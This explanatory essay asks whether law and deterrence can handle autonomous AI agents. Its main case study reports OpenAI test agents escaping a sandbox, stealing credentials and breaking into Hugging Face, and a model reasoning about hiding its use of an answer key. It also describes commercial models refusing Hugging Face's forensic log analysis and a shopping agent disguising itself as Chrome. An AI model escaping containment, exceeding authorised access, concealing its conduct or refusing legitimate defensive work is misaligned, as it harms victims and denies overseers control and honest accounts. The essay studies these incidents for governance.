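# Can law, policing, deterrence and diplomacy work when AI agents act on their own?

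## What institutions assume about who is acting

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Courts, police forces, security services and foreign ministries built their methods around people, companies and states. These methods mostly rely on finding out who did something, reaching them, and imposing consequences. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how well the methods will work when software acts on its own. The disagreement became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* takes this incident as its starting point.

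### Agents and the people around them

An ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent takes actions itself. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software around a language model lets it plan, remember and use tools. The system splits a large task into smaller ones, stores what it finds, and calls other programs to search the web, read a company's files or pay for something. Kolt gives the example of a holiday abroad, for which the agent would have to compare destinations against the traveller's budget, plan the route, book flights and rooms, and arrange a visa. The traveller approves the goal and perhaps none of the steps that follow. For a lawyer, this matters more than any technical feature, because approval of a step is what normally ties it to a human decision.

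The developer trains the model behind an AI agent, the deployer puts the agent to work, and the user gives it a task. The principal is whoever the agent acts for. If a bank uses an AI company's model to answer its customers, the AI company is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the customer typing a request is the user. The principal is presumably the bank, although the customer may well think otherwise.

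These roles can be hard to tell apart. A person who asks Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, to buy shoes looks like both user and principal. But according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Meta plans to charge a business a fee whenever Muse helps it complete a sale. That fee would give Meta its own interest in where the shoes come from. Kolt leaves open how far a company that builds an agent may expect it to serve the company's commercial interests too.

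The legal meaning of "agent" is easy to confuse with the one used for AI. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, under which a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. Programs are, "at present", instruments of the persons who use them.

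Company figures give a partial idea of how many agents are in use. Meta reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in the six weeks to 21 October 2026. A quarter of them use it daily, shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is above $200. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of them, though some of those agents may do little or nothing. There is better evidence that agents increasingly take actions rather than only read information. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked downloads of the add-on tools that connect agents to other software. Tools that change something in an outside system, for instance by running code, rose from 24% of monthly downloads to 65%.

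### What the institutions do

Law sets rules for persons, a term that covers companies and many other organisations as well as human beings. A court can order a person to pay for harm, to stop doing something or, in a criminal case, to go to prison. Most serious crimes require proof of intent, meaning the accused's state of mind when they acted. Civil claims often require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and under strict liability the claimant need not show even that. Police forces detect crimes, identify who committed them and bring those persons before a court.

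Diplomacy takes place between states. Governments sign treaties, lodge protests, trade favours and impose sanctions, and the rules of state responsibility define when an act counts as a state's under international law. A treaty constrains a private company, or a program, only through a government that enforces it at home.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. Prosecutors, regulators and armed forces depend on it because each could physically stop only a small part of what people might do.

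### Six assumptions about the actor

Despite their differences, law, policing, deterrence and diplomacy share assumptions about who is acting. People had little reason to state these assumptions while nearly every actor matched them.

1. Somebody can identify the actor. Attribution, the work of establishing who is behind an act, comes before any trial or protest. Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that where a human being ought to be liable for an AI's act, finding the human in charge is the necessary first step. Copies make that hard. In their hypothetical, one copy of a model authorises one decision somewhere in a long chain of AI systems, and a court that confuses it with its twins will blame the wrong principal.

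2. The actor is somewhere. Jurisdiction, a state's authority to make rules for an act, try it or enforce a judgment on it, depends largely on territory. A suspect has a body, and a company has an office and a bank account. An agent's developer, the server that runs it and the account it spends from may sit in three countries, with the victim in a fourth.

3. The actor moves at human speed. A summons, a search warrant or a diplomatic protest leaves the other side hours or weeks to reconsider. Those intervals do some of the work of keeping order, and they are no use if the harm is complete before an official has read the first report.

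4. Human labour limits what the actor can do. A fraudster can make only so many telephone calls in a day, and one who hires helpers acquires witnesses. Software has no such ceiling: its owner can run as many copies of a trained system as the computing budget allows.

5. The actor has intentions. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who hands a start-up's work to a team of agents and does not supervise them. One of the agents writes glowing forecasts for investors. Had an employee knowingly written false ones, a prosecutor would have a fraud case. Here the founder may have known nothing, and no court recognises a state of mind in the program.

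6. A court, or another state, can punish the actor. Prison works on people who value their freedom, fines on people and companies that value money, sanctions on governments that value trade. Each needs an actor with something to lose.

None of these assumptions ever held completely. Anonymous letters have no signature, pirates stayed outside every state's territory, and a company can't be jailed. Institutions coped because such exceptions were few, or because they could eventually trace them to a person. An AI agent can strain several of these assumptions at once during ordinary work.

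Machine-learning researchers say a model fails to generalise when it does well on the kinds of examples it trained on but badly on new kinds. Rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a lawsuit begins when an officer hands the papers to the defendant at home. This rule might work for centuries for every defendant who has a home, but that record is no evidence that it would work for a defendant without one.

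### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard formal account goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* treated offenders as people who weigh costs against gains. In its simplest version, a threat deters an act when

p × F > g

where p is the probability of punishment, F is the penalty and g is what the offender gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 100 and the penalty 1,000. If 15% of offenders end up paying, the expected penalty is 0.15 × 1,000 = 150. That is more than the act is worth, and a calculating person stays honest. Let detection fall to 5% and the expected penalty drops to 50. The same act under the same statute now pays. Break-even lies at 10%, and to restore deterrence at 5% a legislature would have to raise the penalty above 2,000.

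Detection can fall without anyone doing their job worse. Say that ten investigators can each solve 15 cases a year, or 150 in all. A would-be offender with a gain of 100 then faces these odds as the number of acts grows:

| Acts per year | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 150 | Yes |
| 1,500 | 10% | 100 | Break-even |
| 3,000 | 5% | 50 | No |
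| 100,000 | 0.15% | 1.50 | No |

The acts in the top row come from people who gain more than 150, or who do not weigh the gain against the likely punishment. Beyond 1,500 acts, offending keeps growing, because people whom the threat used to deter join in and each new act lowers the odds of punishment for all the others. At 100,000 acts, the penalty would have to exceed about 66,700 to deter someone who would gain 100, and few such people could pay that. Crime takes labour, which helps keep most offences near the top of the table. Someone running many copies of an agent could push an offence towards the bottom without recruiting accomplices.

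Real offenders do not seem to treat the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable, although in theory a heavier penalty makes up for a lower chance of punishment. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological study of AI models that take shortcuts, cites Daniel Nagin's 2013 work for the finding that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sanction.

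More investigators would help, but keeping the rate at 15% with 100,000 acts would take 1,000 of them instead of ten. Solving many acts at once would help more. If 50 operators are behind all 100,000 acts, the original ten investigators could pursue every operator under two conditions. A case against an operator must take no longer than an ordinary one, which is optimistic. The investigators must also be able to tell which acts belong together, which explains the interest in agent identifiers (records or credentials that link an agent to a responsible person or organisation).

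### Whose incentives the penalty changes

Becker's inequality describes somebody who compares the fine, F, with the gain from the offence, g. When software acts, a person or company elsewhere usually makes that comparison. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". An agent pursues the objectives its training and instructions have given it, and a fine affects its choices only if the fine is factored into those objectives.

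*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports a small test of rules and sanctions in a simulated society of AI agents. Most sanctioned agents committed another crime, and the median time to the next one was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Its profile included instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a drawback. The experiment is weak evidence about agents in general because nearly all the sanctions fell on one character instructed to make trouble, but it does show that an agent can read a penalty and continue as before when its instructions favor the penalized behavior.

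A developer could in principle train an agent to value money or freedom, so that fines and confinement could deter it. Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent with its own money at stake has a reason to favour itself over its principal, which is the conflict that agency law exists to control. An agent that values its freedom also has a reason to resist shutdown.

That leaves the developer, the deployer and the user. The inequality applies unchanged to a person who sends an agent out to steal, since the gain and the penalty fall on the same person. For a company whose agent does something the company never wanted, g is the money the company saved by skipping precautions. Suppose that tests and restrictions costing 100 would have prevented the act. A company facing a 15% chance of paying 1,000 should buy them, but one that cares only about money should not if the chance is 5%. *Guardrails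 Between Agents* likewise says that courts, contracts, liability and regulation still apply to the organisations that run agents, and in another of its experiments an operator did the cheating, not an agent.

### Will existing law stretch?

A classic argument that existing law can handle a new technology is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), an American federal judge's address to a symposium on internet law. The title comes from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no course in the law of the horse. Many cases concern horse sales, horse racing or people kicked by horses, but a student who read only those cases would learn contract and tort badly. Easterbrook thought the same was true of cyberspace, and that lawyers should get the general rules right and then apply them. Easterbrook also doubted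 that lawyers could predict a new technology well enough to write special rules for it.

Easterbrook's passage on easy copying is the most relevant to agents. He argued that if breaking the law becomes easier and more attractive, prosecutors may need more resources, but that this is no reason to change the substance of the law. On the invented figures, this means hiring another 990 investigators. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that we can learn something general about regulation from the particulars of cyberspace.

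Courts have long experience of harm that people cause through something or someone else. Employers pay for wrongs that employees commit on the job. In many legal systems the owner of a dangerous animal pays for injuries even after taking care, and a creditor can have a court seize a ship. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by an employee of the security company KnowBe4, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that a program has no legal personality and so cannot absorb anyone's liability, and that the organisation that deployed it decided what it could reach and which tools it could use. Statutes such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act already forbid unauthorised access. The article concedes that intent is harder to establish, and focuses instead on whether the organisation could have foreseen the act and took reasonable steps to prevent it. That is a good basis for a negligence claim,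 but less useful for a criminal charge that requires somebody to have meant the result.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* examines how law and economics control human agents, and concludes that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple counterpart for software. Bonuses and penalties work through self-interest, which a program may lack. They also target disloyalty, whereas Kolt expects much of the harm to come from incompetence at unfamiliar tasks. (The agent that broke into Hugging Face doesn't fit that description well, since it got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.) Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work faster than people can follow, and asking people to supervise a system meant to outperform them is somewhat circular. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they would have the same weaknesses, and monitoring finds problems without fixing them.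 Enforcement against a human agent can include dismissal, court penalties and a reputation damaged by gossip. But switching off a program that runs something important may be disruptive, some programs may resist it, and fines or disgrace won't deter an agent that is indifferent to them.

The argument is narrower than it may sound. In *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt wrote that lawyers are not "starting with a blank slate", and would make liability one of the principles behind new rules. Kolt also grants that software can keep detailed records of its own activity, which few employees do, and cites Lawrence Solum's old observation that corporations pose a similar problem for punishment. Lee takes a similar position in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025). Lee finds that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" of AI agents, but would rework those tools before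 giving them up.

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a fine has to be imposed on a person or a company, but they disagree about whether that person or company had enough control for the fine to do any good. If a deployer could neither foresee nor observe what its agent did, a court may find that it took reasonable care, and a victim suing in negligence gets nothing. Strict liability closes this gap, but it makes careful firms liable too. Treating the program as a legal agent might even widen the gap. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, notes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so a deployer could escape liability when the software had gone furthest beyond its authority.

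Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes much further than Kolt, arguing that autonomous AI falls outside the distinction between legal and illegal because no legal person performs its reasoning and sanctions neither motivate nor affect it. This may be right about the program, but the company that runs it is a legal person with assets. Enforcing the law against that company can still be difficult. Veitch draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that large firms cross borders easily while small, under-resourced authorities each enforce the law in their own territory. Veitch's more troubling example is an agent that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no single operator, and manages its own money and computing power, because a court might find nobody to fine.

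In a 2026 paper on liability for agents, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan finds that all five liability doctrines tested, including strict liability, fail when an agent has no identifiable developer or deployer, because there is nobody to hold responsible. Rajagopalan separates these agents from those that one firm both builds and deploys, and from those with a known developer and a different known deployer. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question, prosecute and replace. The comparison with ships, animals and employees therefore holds as long as there is an owner or employer to sue, and the claim that existing law is enough depends on investigators continuing to find one.

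## The break-in at Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's production systems. The company's staff concluded from the pattern of activity that the intruder was an AI agent. They reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the models off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Many agents worked on the test at once. Some escaped the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and went looking there.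 They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to do this. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, as saying that the agent did it "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

### Nine days to a name

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

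| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and its report to law enforcement; it does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network |
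| 20 | The two companies match the stolen credentials |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Identification came nine days after the intrusion began, seven after it ended, and four after Hugging Face's public notice. That is quick for computer crime, where investigators often need months and may never name anyone, but it was far too slow to limit the harm. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In that timeline, the agents go from a first foothold to administrator control of several Hugging Face systems in under 13 hours.

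The identification depended on a lot of luck. The alert of 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI says contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. At first nobody saw a connection. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had used for storage on a third company's service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and that it had come across the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

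If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate and no reason to make that call. The match was also possible only because the victim had kept good records and was willing to compare them with another company's.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaw they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered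 a faster response.

### Did the FBI tell OpenAI?

According to one account, for which there is little evidence, the FBI telephoned OpenAI on 18 or 19 July to say that OpenAI's agent was responsible for the break-in. If that is right, the police managed to identify the source within about a week.

The claim that the FBI alerted OpenAI may have grown out of a Reuters report, which Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* retells. Reuters' sources said that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible. That sequence does not mean that the FBI passed anything on to OpenAI. In its account of its response, OpenAI mentions no call from the FBI and credits its own monitoring and the matched credentials. On a Lawfare podcast, the law scholar Peter Salib said instead that Hugging Face had told OpenAI that it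 appeared to be the attacker.

The accounts also differ on when the companies first spoke. Reuters' sources, who included Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, said it was on 20 July, while OpenAI says it made contact on 17 July. Both could be true if the earlier message was a routine customer enquiry that Wolf never saw. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies, but did not say which.

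The FBI could settle the matter but has declined to comment. In its public statement, Hugging Face did not say which agencies it had told (The National, 2026). OpenAI has little reason to publicise a call from the police, so its silence does not show that it never received one. Still, the detailed accounts of 20 July are consistent with each other without any role for the FBI. Most likely, the bureau had a complaint on file and the two companies solved the case between themselves.

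### Models that would not read the evidence

Hugging Face's staff wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, but their requests contained large quantities of genuine attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

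Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. With it, Hugging Face finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without any stolen credentials leaving its own machines. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out how odd it was for an American company to use a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one.

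Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, though it did not conclude that providers should drop their filters. The same advice applies to police forces, because a detective with an ordinary commercial subscription would presumably meet the same refusals unless the provider had arranged special access. But few forces have the hardware or staff to run a large model themselves. As an AI company, Hugging Face was probably one of the victims best placed to get round the refusals.

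### "Knowingly" and "intentionally"

By 21 July investigators had a known victim, a detailed record of the intrusion, and a company that admitted its system was responsible. These are usually what a criminal case needs most, but there was still no obvious defendant. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its broadest offence is to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information. For damage, the Act has three further offences:

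- knowingly sending a program or command, and thereby intentionally causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and recklessly causing damage;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and causing damage and loss, even by accident.

A defendant can therefore be convicted for being careless about the damage, but not for being careless about the access. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's ..." at the time (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

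The access at Hugging Face was almost certainly unauthorised, since the agents used other people's credentials and exploited software flaws. (Authorisation is harder to judge when a user lends an agent their own login, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.) It is difficult, however, to find a person who intended the break-in.

| Candidate | What they meant or knew | Intentional access without authorisation? |
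|---|---|---|
| The tester who started the run | Meant the agents to attack practice targets inside the sandbox | No |
| The on-call staff of 27 June | Knew that agents were misusing an internal OpenAI service | No |
| OpenAI as a company | Had warnings about the sandbox; linked itself to Hugging Face on 20 July | Probably not |
| The agents | Entered with other people's credentials | The conduct fits, but no court can try a program |

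Under American federal law, a company is criminally liable when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and means, at least in part, to benefit the company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, drew on this rule at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He suggested that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long reports on what happened at OpenAI would make them read like an indictment that included a confession.

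That seems right as a description of the conduct, but replacing the agent with an employee adds an element that the real case lacks. An employee is a person who can legally have intent, so the employee's intent becomes the company's. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", this would be hard to attribute to the company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

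A prosecutor might try to combine what different employees knew, which some American courts have allowed. One team at OpenAI had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. The on-call staff knew about the activity in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating with one another. Together, these facts show that the company knew agents could get out of its sandbox, but not that it knew they were inside Hugging Face.

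Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that repetition changes this: only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its models might behave this way. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju thinks, another would be at least "knowing". The argument has some force, but it stretches the meaning of "knowing". Criminal lawyers generally say that someone knew a result would happen only if they were practically certain of it. Running a test while aware that it might go wrong is reckless, and the Act does not punish reckless access. A company would be in much more legal danger if it kept running the same test with the same security hole and deliberately avoided looking at the results.

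Whether the agents had anything like a guilty mind is a separate question. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, noticed that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it requested only a simulation. Carreira got the impression that it "wasn't trying to break things". Not meaning to do damage would not help a human defendant, because the access offence does not require malice. Someone who broke into a company's servers only to look up the answers to a test would still be guilty.

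There is also some evidence that models break rules they can represent as rules. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes an earlier test at Anthropic, in which the model Claude Mythos came across an answer key on a badly configured machine. Researchers used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into words, and the output showed the model working out how to hide what it had done. If a person had reasoned this way, a jury might well take it as proof that they knew they were breaking the rules.

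### The student and the worm

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and tried to keep the worm from drawing attention. Before copying itself onto a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Administrators could have blocked the worm by faking a "yes", so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

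The one-in-seven rate was far too high, so copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

On appeal, Morris argued that the prosecution should have had to prove that he intended to cause the damage. The Act as it then stood punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused loss. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had meant to enter other people's computers, so it made no difference that the worm went much further than he had planned. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

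Like Morris, OpenAI's staff built something that could break into computers, misjudged how it would behave and lost control of it, but two points count in their favour. Morris intended the first unauthorised entry and misjudged only how many would follow, whereas OpenAI's testers intended entry into practice machines that belonged to the test, so the first unauthorised entry was itself an accident. The court's reading of the Act's history also helps them. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access provision, partly to spare people who stumble into someone else's files by mistake.

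*Morris* therefore applies well to a person who sends an agent into one company's network without permission, after which it spreads to a hundred others. The person can't use not expecting the spread as a defense. The case does not cover a developer who never aimed the agent at anybody.

### The prosecutors' view

Former prosecutors mostly doubt that the Act, which critics have long called too broad, reaches these cases. Leonard Bailey, who led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Act for a charge. Raj called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to break into anything.

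Michael Zweiback, a former chief of the cybercrime section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, was more willing to consider a case. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one. But under the Act, recklessness about damage matters only if somebody has intentionally gained access, so a prosecutor would need another statute or a bold reading of this one.

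The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government could not punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal later altered and spread. OpenAI built its model lawfully and lost control of it without a criminal's involvement, so it fits neither description, and Patel's approach would leave such companies alone. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. As of 24 September the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the incidents.

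The White House has cited the Act in an executive order that directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally or to further other crimes. Prosecutors may now give such cases higher priority, but a president cannot remove the word "intentionally" from a statute by order. The order is most useful against people who deliberately use an agent to break into computers, and the Act already covered them.

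A developer in OpenAI's position has almost no chance of being criminally punished, and better detective work would not change that, so any deterrent has to come from elsewhere. Ohm told the Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices could both support civil claims, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. California's suit against OpenAI is a civil one. The Act allows victims to sue for their losses, but it rules out claims for the negligent design of software, which is close to what a victim would want to allege here.

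Hugging Face has been conciliatory. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

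### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already opened a congressional investigation into the incident and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on 1 October. Hawley said the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also make clear that existing criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

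Recklessness would fit these facts far better than intent. A prosecutor would point to the alert of 27 June, the compromise that responders found on 5 July and the decision to resume testing two days later. OpenAI could answer that it had patched the known flaw and tightened access before resuming, and that the agents then escaped through a previously unknown one. A jury could reasonably convict or acquit. Kajunju's point about repetition would also matter more under a recklessness standard, because every published incident makes it harder for the next company to say that it was unaware of the risk.

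Prosecutors couldn't use the bill to convict anyone for the July 2026 break-in, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee that held the hearing stressed competition with China instead.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

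OpenAI was the first of several companies to admit to such an incident. Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and began reviewing whether models could reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during testing had let a model reach the internet on its own and hack another company. Google had made a similar disclosure by late September, when Tucker reported on all three. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had entered government systems, including an Australian Medicare portal.

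Four competitors, each with its own models and security staff, had the same kind of accident within a few months, which makes it less likely that the Hugging Face break-in was a freak event at one careless company. Each company described its break-in as an unintended by-product of testing, which is close to a complete defence under the Act.

### What police would have known

Hugging Face could have given detectives the log, the stolen credentials, the names of the outside services the agents had used and, by 20 July at the latest, the name of an OpenAI server. With court orders to those services, investigators would probably have reached OpenAI eventually. Delangue said afterwards that Hugging Face had already suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

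But this trail leads only to a computer network. A criminal who had taken over OpenAI's machines would have left much the same traces as an agent that had escaped from them. Only OpenAI's internal records could show that the attack came out of a test, which model was mainly responsible and what staff had known in June. OpenAI chose what to publish from those records. It also chose the outsiders it brought in, including the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

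Astral Codex Ten asks whether OpenAI came forward only because law enforcement was already looking into the attack, and if so, how many similar cases nobody has heard about. OpenAI went public one day after the credentials matched, but by then Hugging Face had the same information and could have named OpenAI itself. The call of 20 July did depend on OpenAI's goodwill, but its staff made it to get some credentials cancelled, before they knew what they were admitting to.

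The less prominent victims are a better guide to what police would miss. OpenAI found that its agents had also broken into four accounts on four other services, and Forlini reports that OpenAI promised to notify the owners of those services directly. Some of them had presumably noticed nothing. Victims who don't notice a break-in don't report it, so police have no case to investigate.

OpenAI's own search may not have found everything either. In September, three weeks after OpenAI published its technical report, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that independent security investigators had concluded that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weeks before the main attack. The investigators also concluded that the agents had used two compromised user accounts to send it malformed files.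 OpenAI had reported that agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, but said it had no evidence of a link to the July break-in.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would make part of this compulsory. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model itself, according to Lieu's office. The preserved records would help investigators considerably. But a duty to report helps only if the company recognises a reportable incident, and on 27 June the people looking at the evidence decided the test could continue.

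## Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's shopping agent entered Amazon's store because its users sent it there, and it kept entering after Amazon forbade it. Someone intended each visit, whereas nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity therefore depends on whose act each visit was and whose permission it needed.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to buy toilet paper on Amazon, and it will make the purchase itself. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a "user-agent string", a line of text by which a program tells a website what it is, that would have identified the Assistant. Amazon blocked the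 Assistant for a while. According to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet got past its defences by presenting itself as Google Chrome. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) finds this part of the case unconvincing, since privacy tools and ordinary browsers leave out identifying strings every day.

Amazon sued in November 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian statute.

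### Two people who could say yes

Amazon has to show, among other things, that Perplexity accessed a computer without authorisation. Access means entering a computer system or a particular part of one, and authorisation is permission to enter. For a customer's password-protected account, that permission could come from the customer or from the company that owns the servers.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco decided that the customer's permission was not enough. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a rival social network had accessed Facebook accounts with the users' consent. The appeals court held that Power also needed Facebook's permission, which it lost when Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank, which can eject that person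 despite the friend's permission.

On 9 March 2026 Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's systems, and told it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on 17 March, before it took effect.

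### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August a unanimous panel threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion barely discusses authorisation, because the panel decided that Amazon would probably fail to show access.

The Act's access offence applies to "whoever" commits it, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so only the user or Perplexity could have committed the offence.

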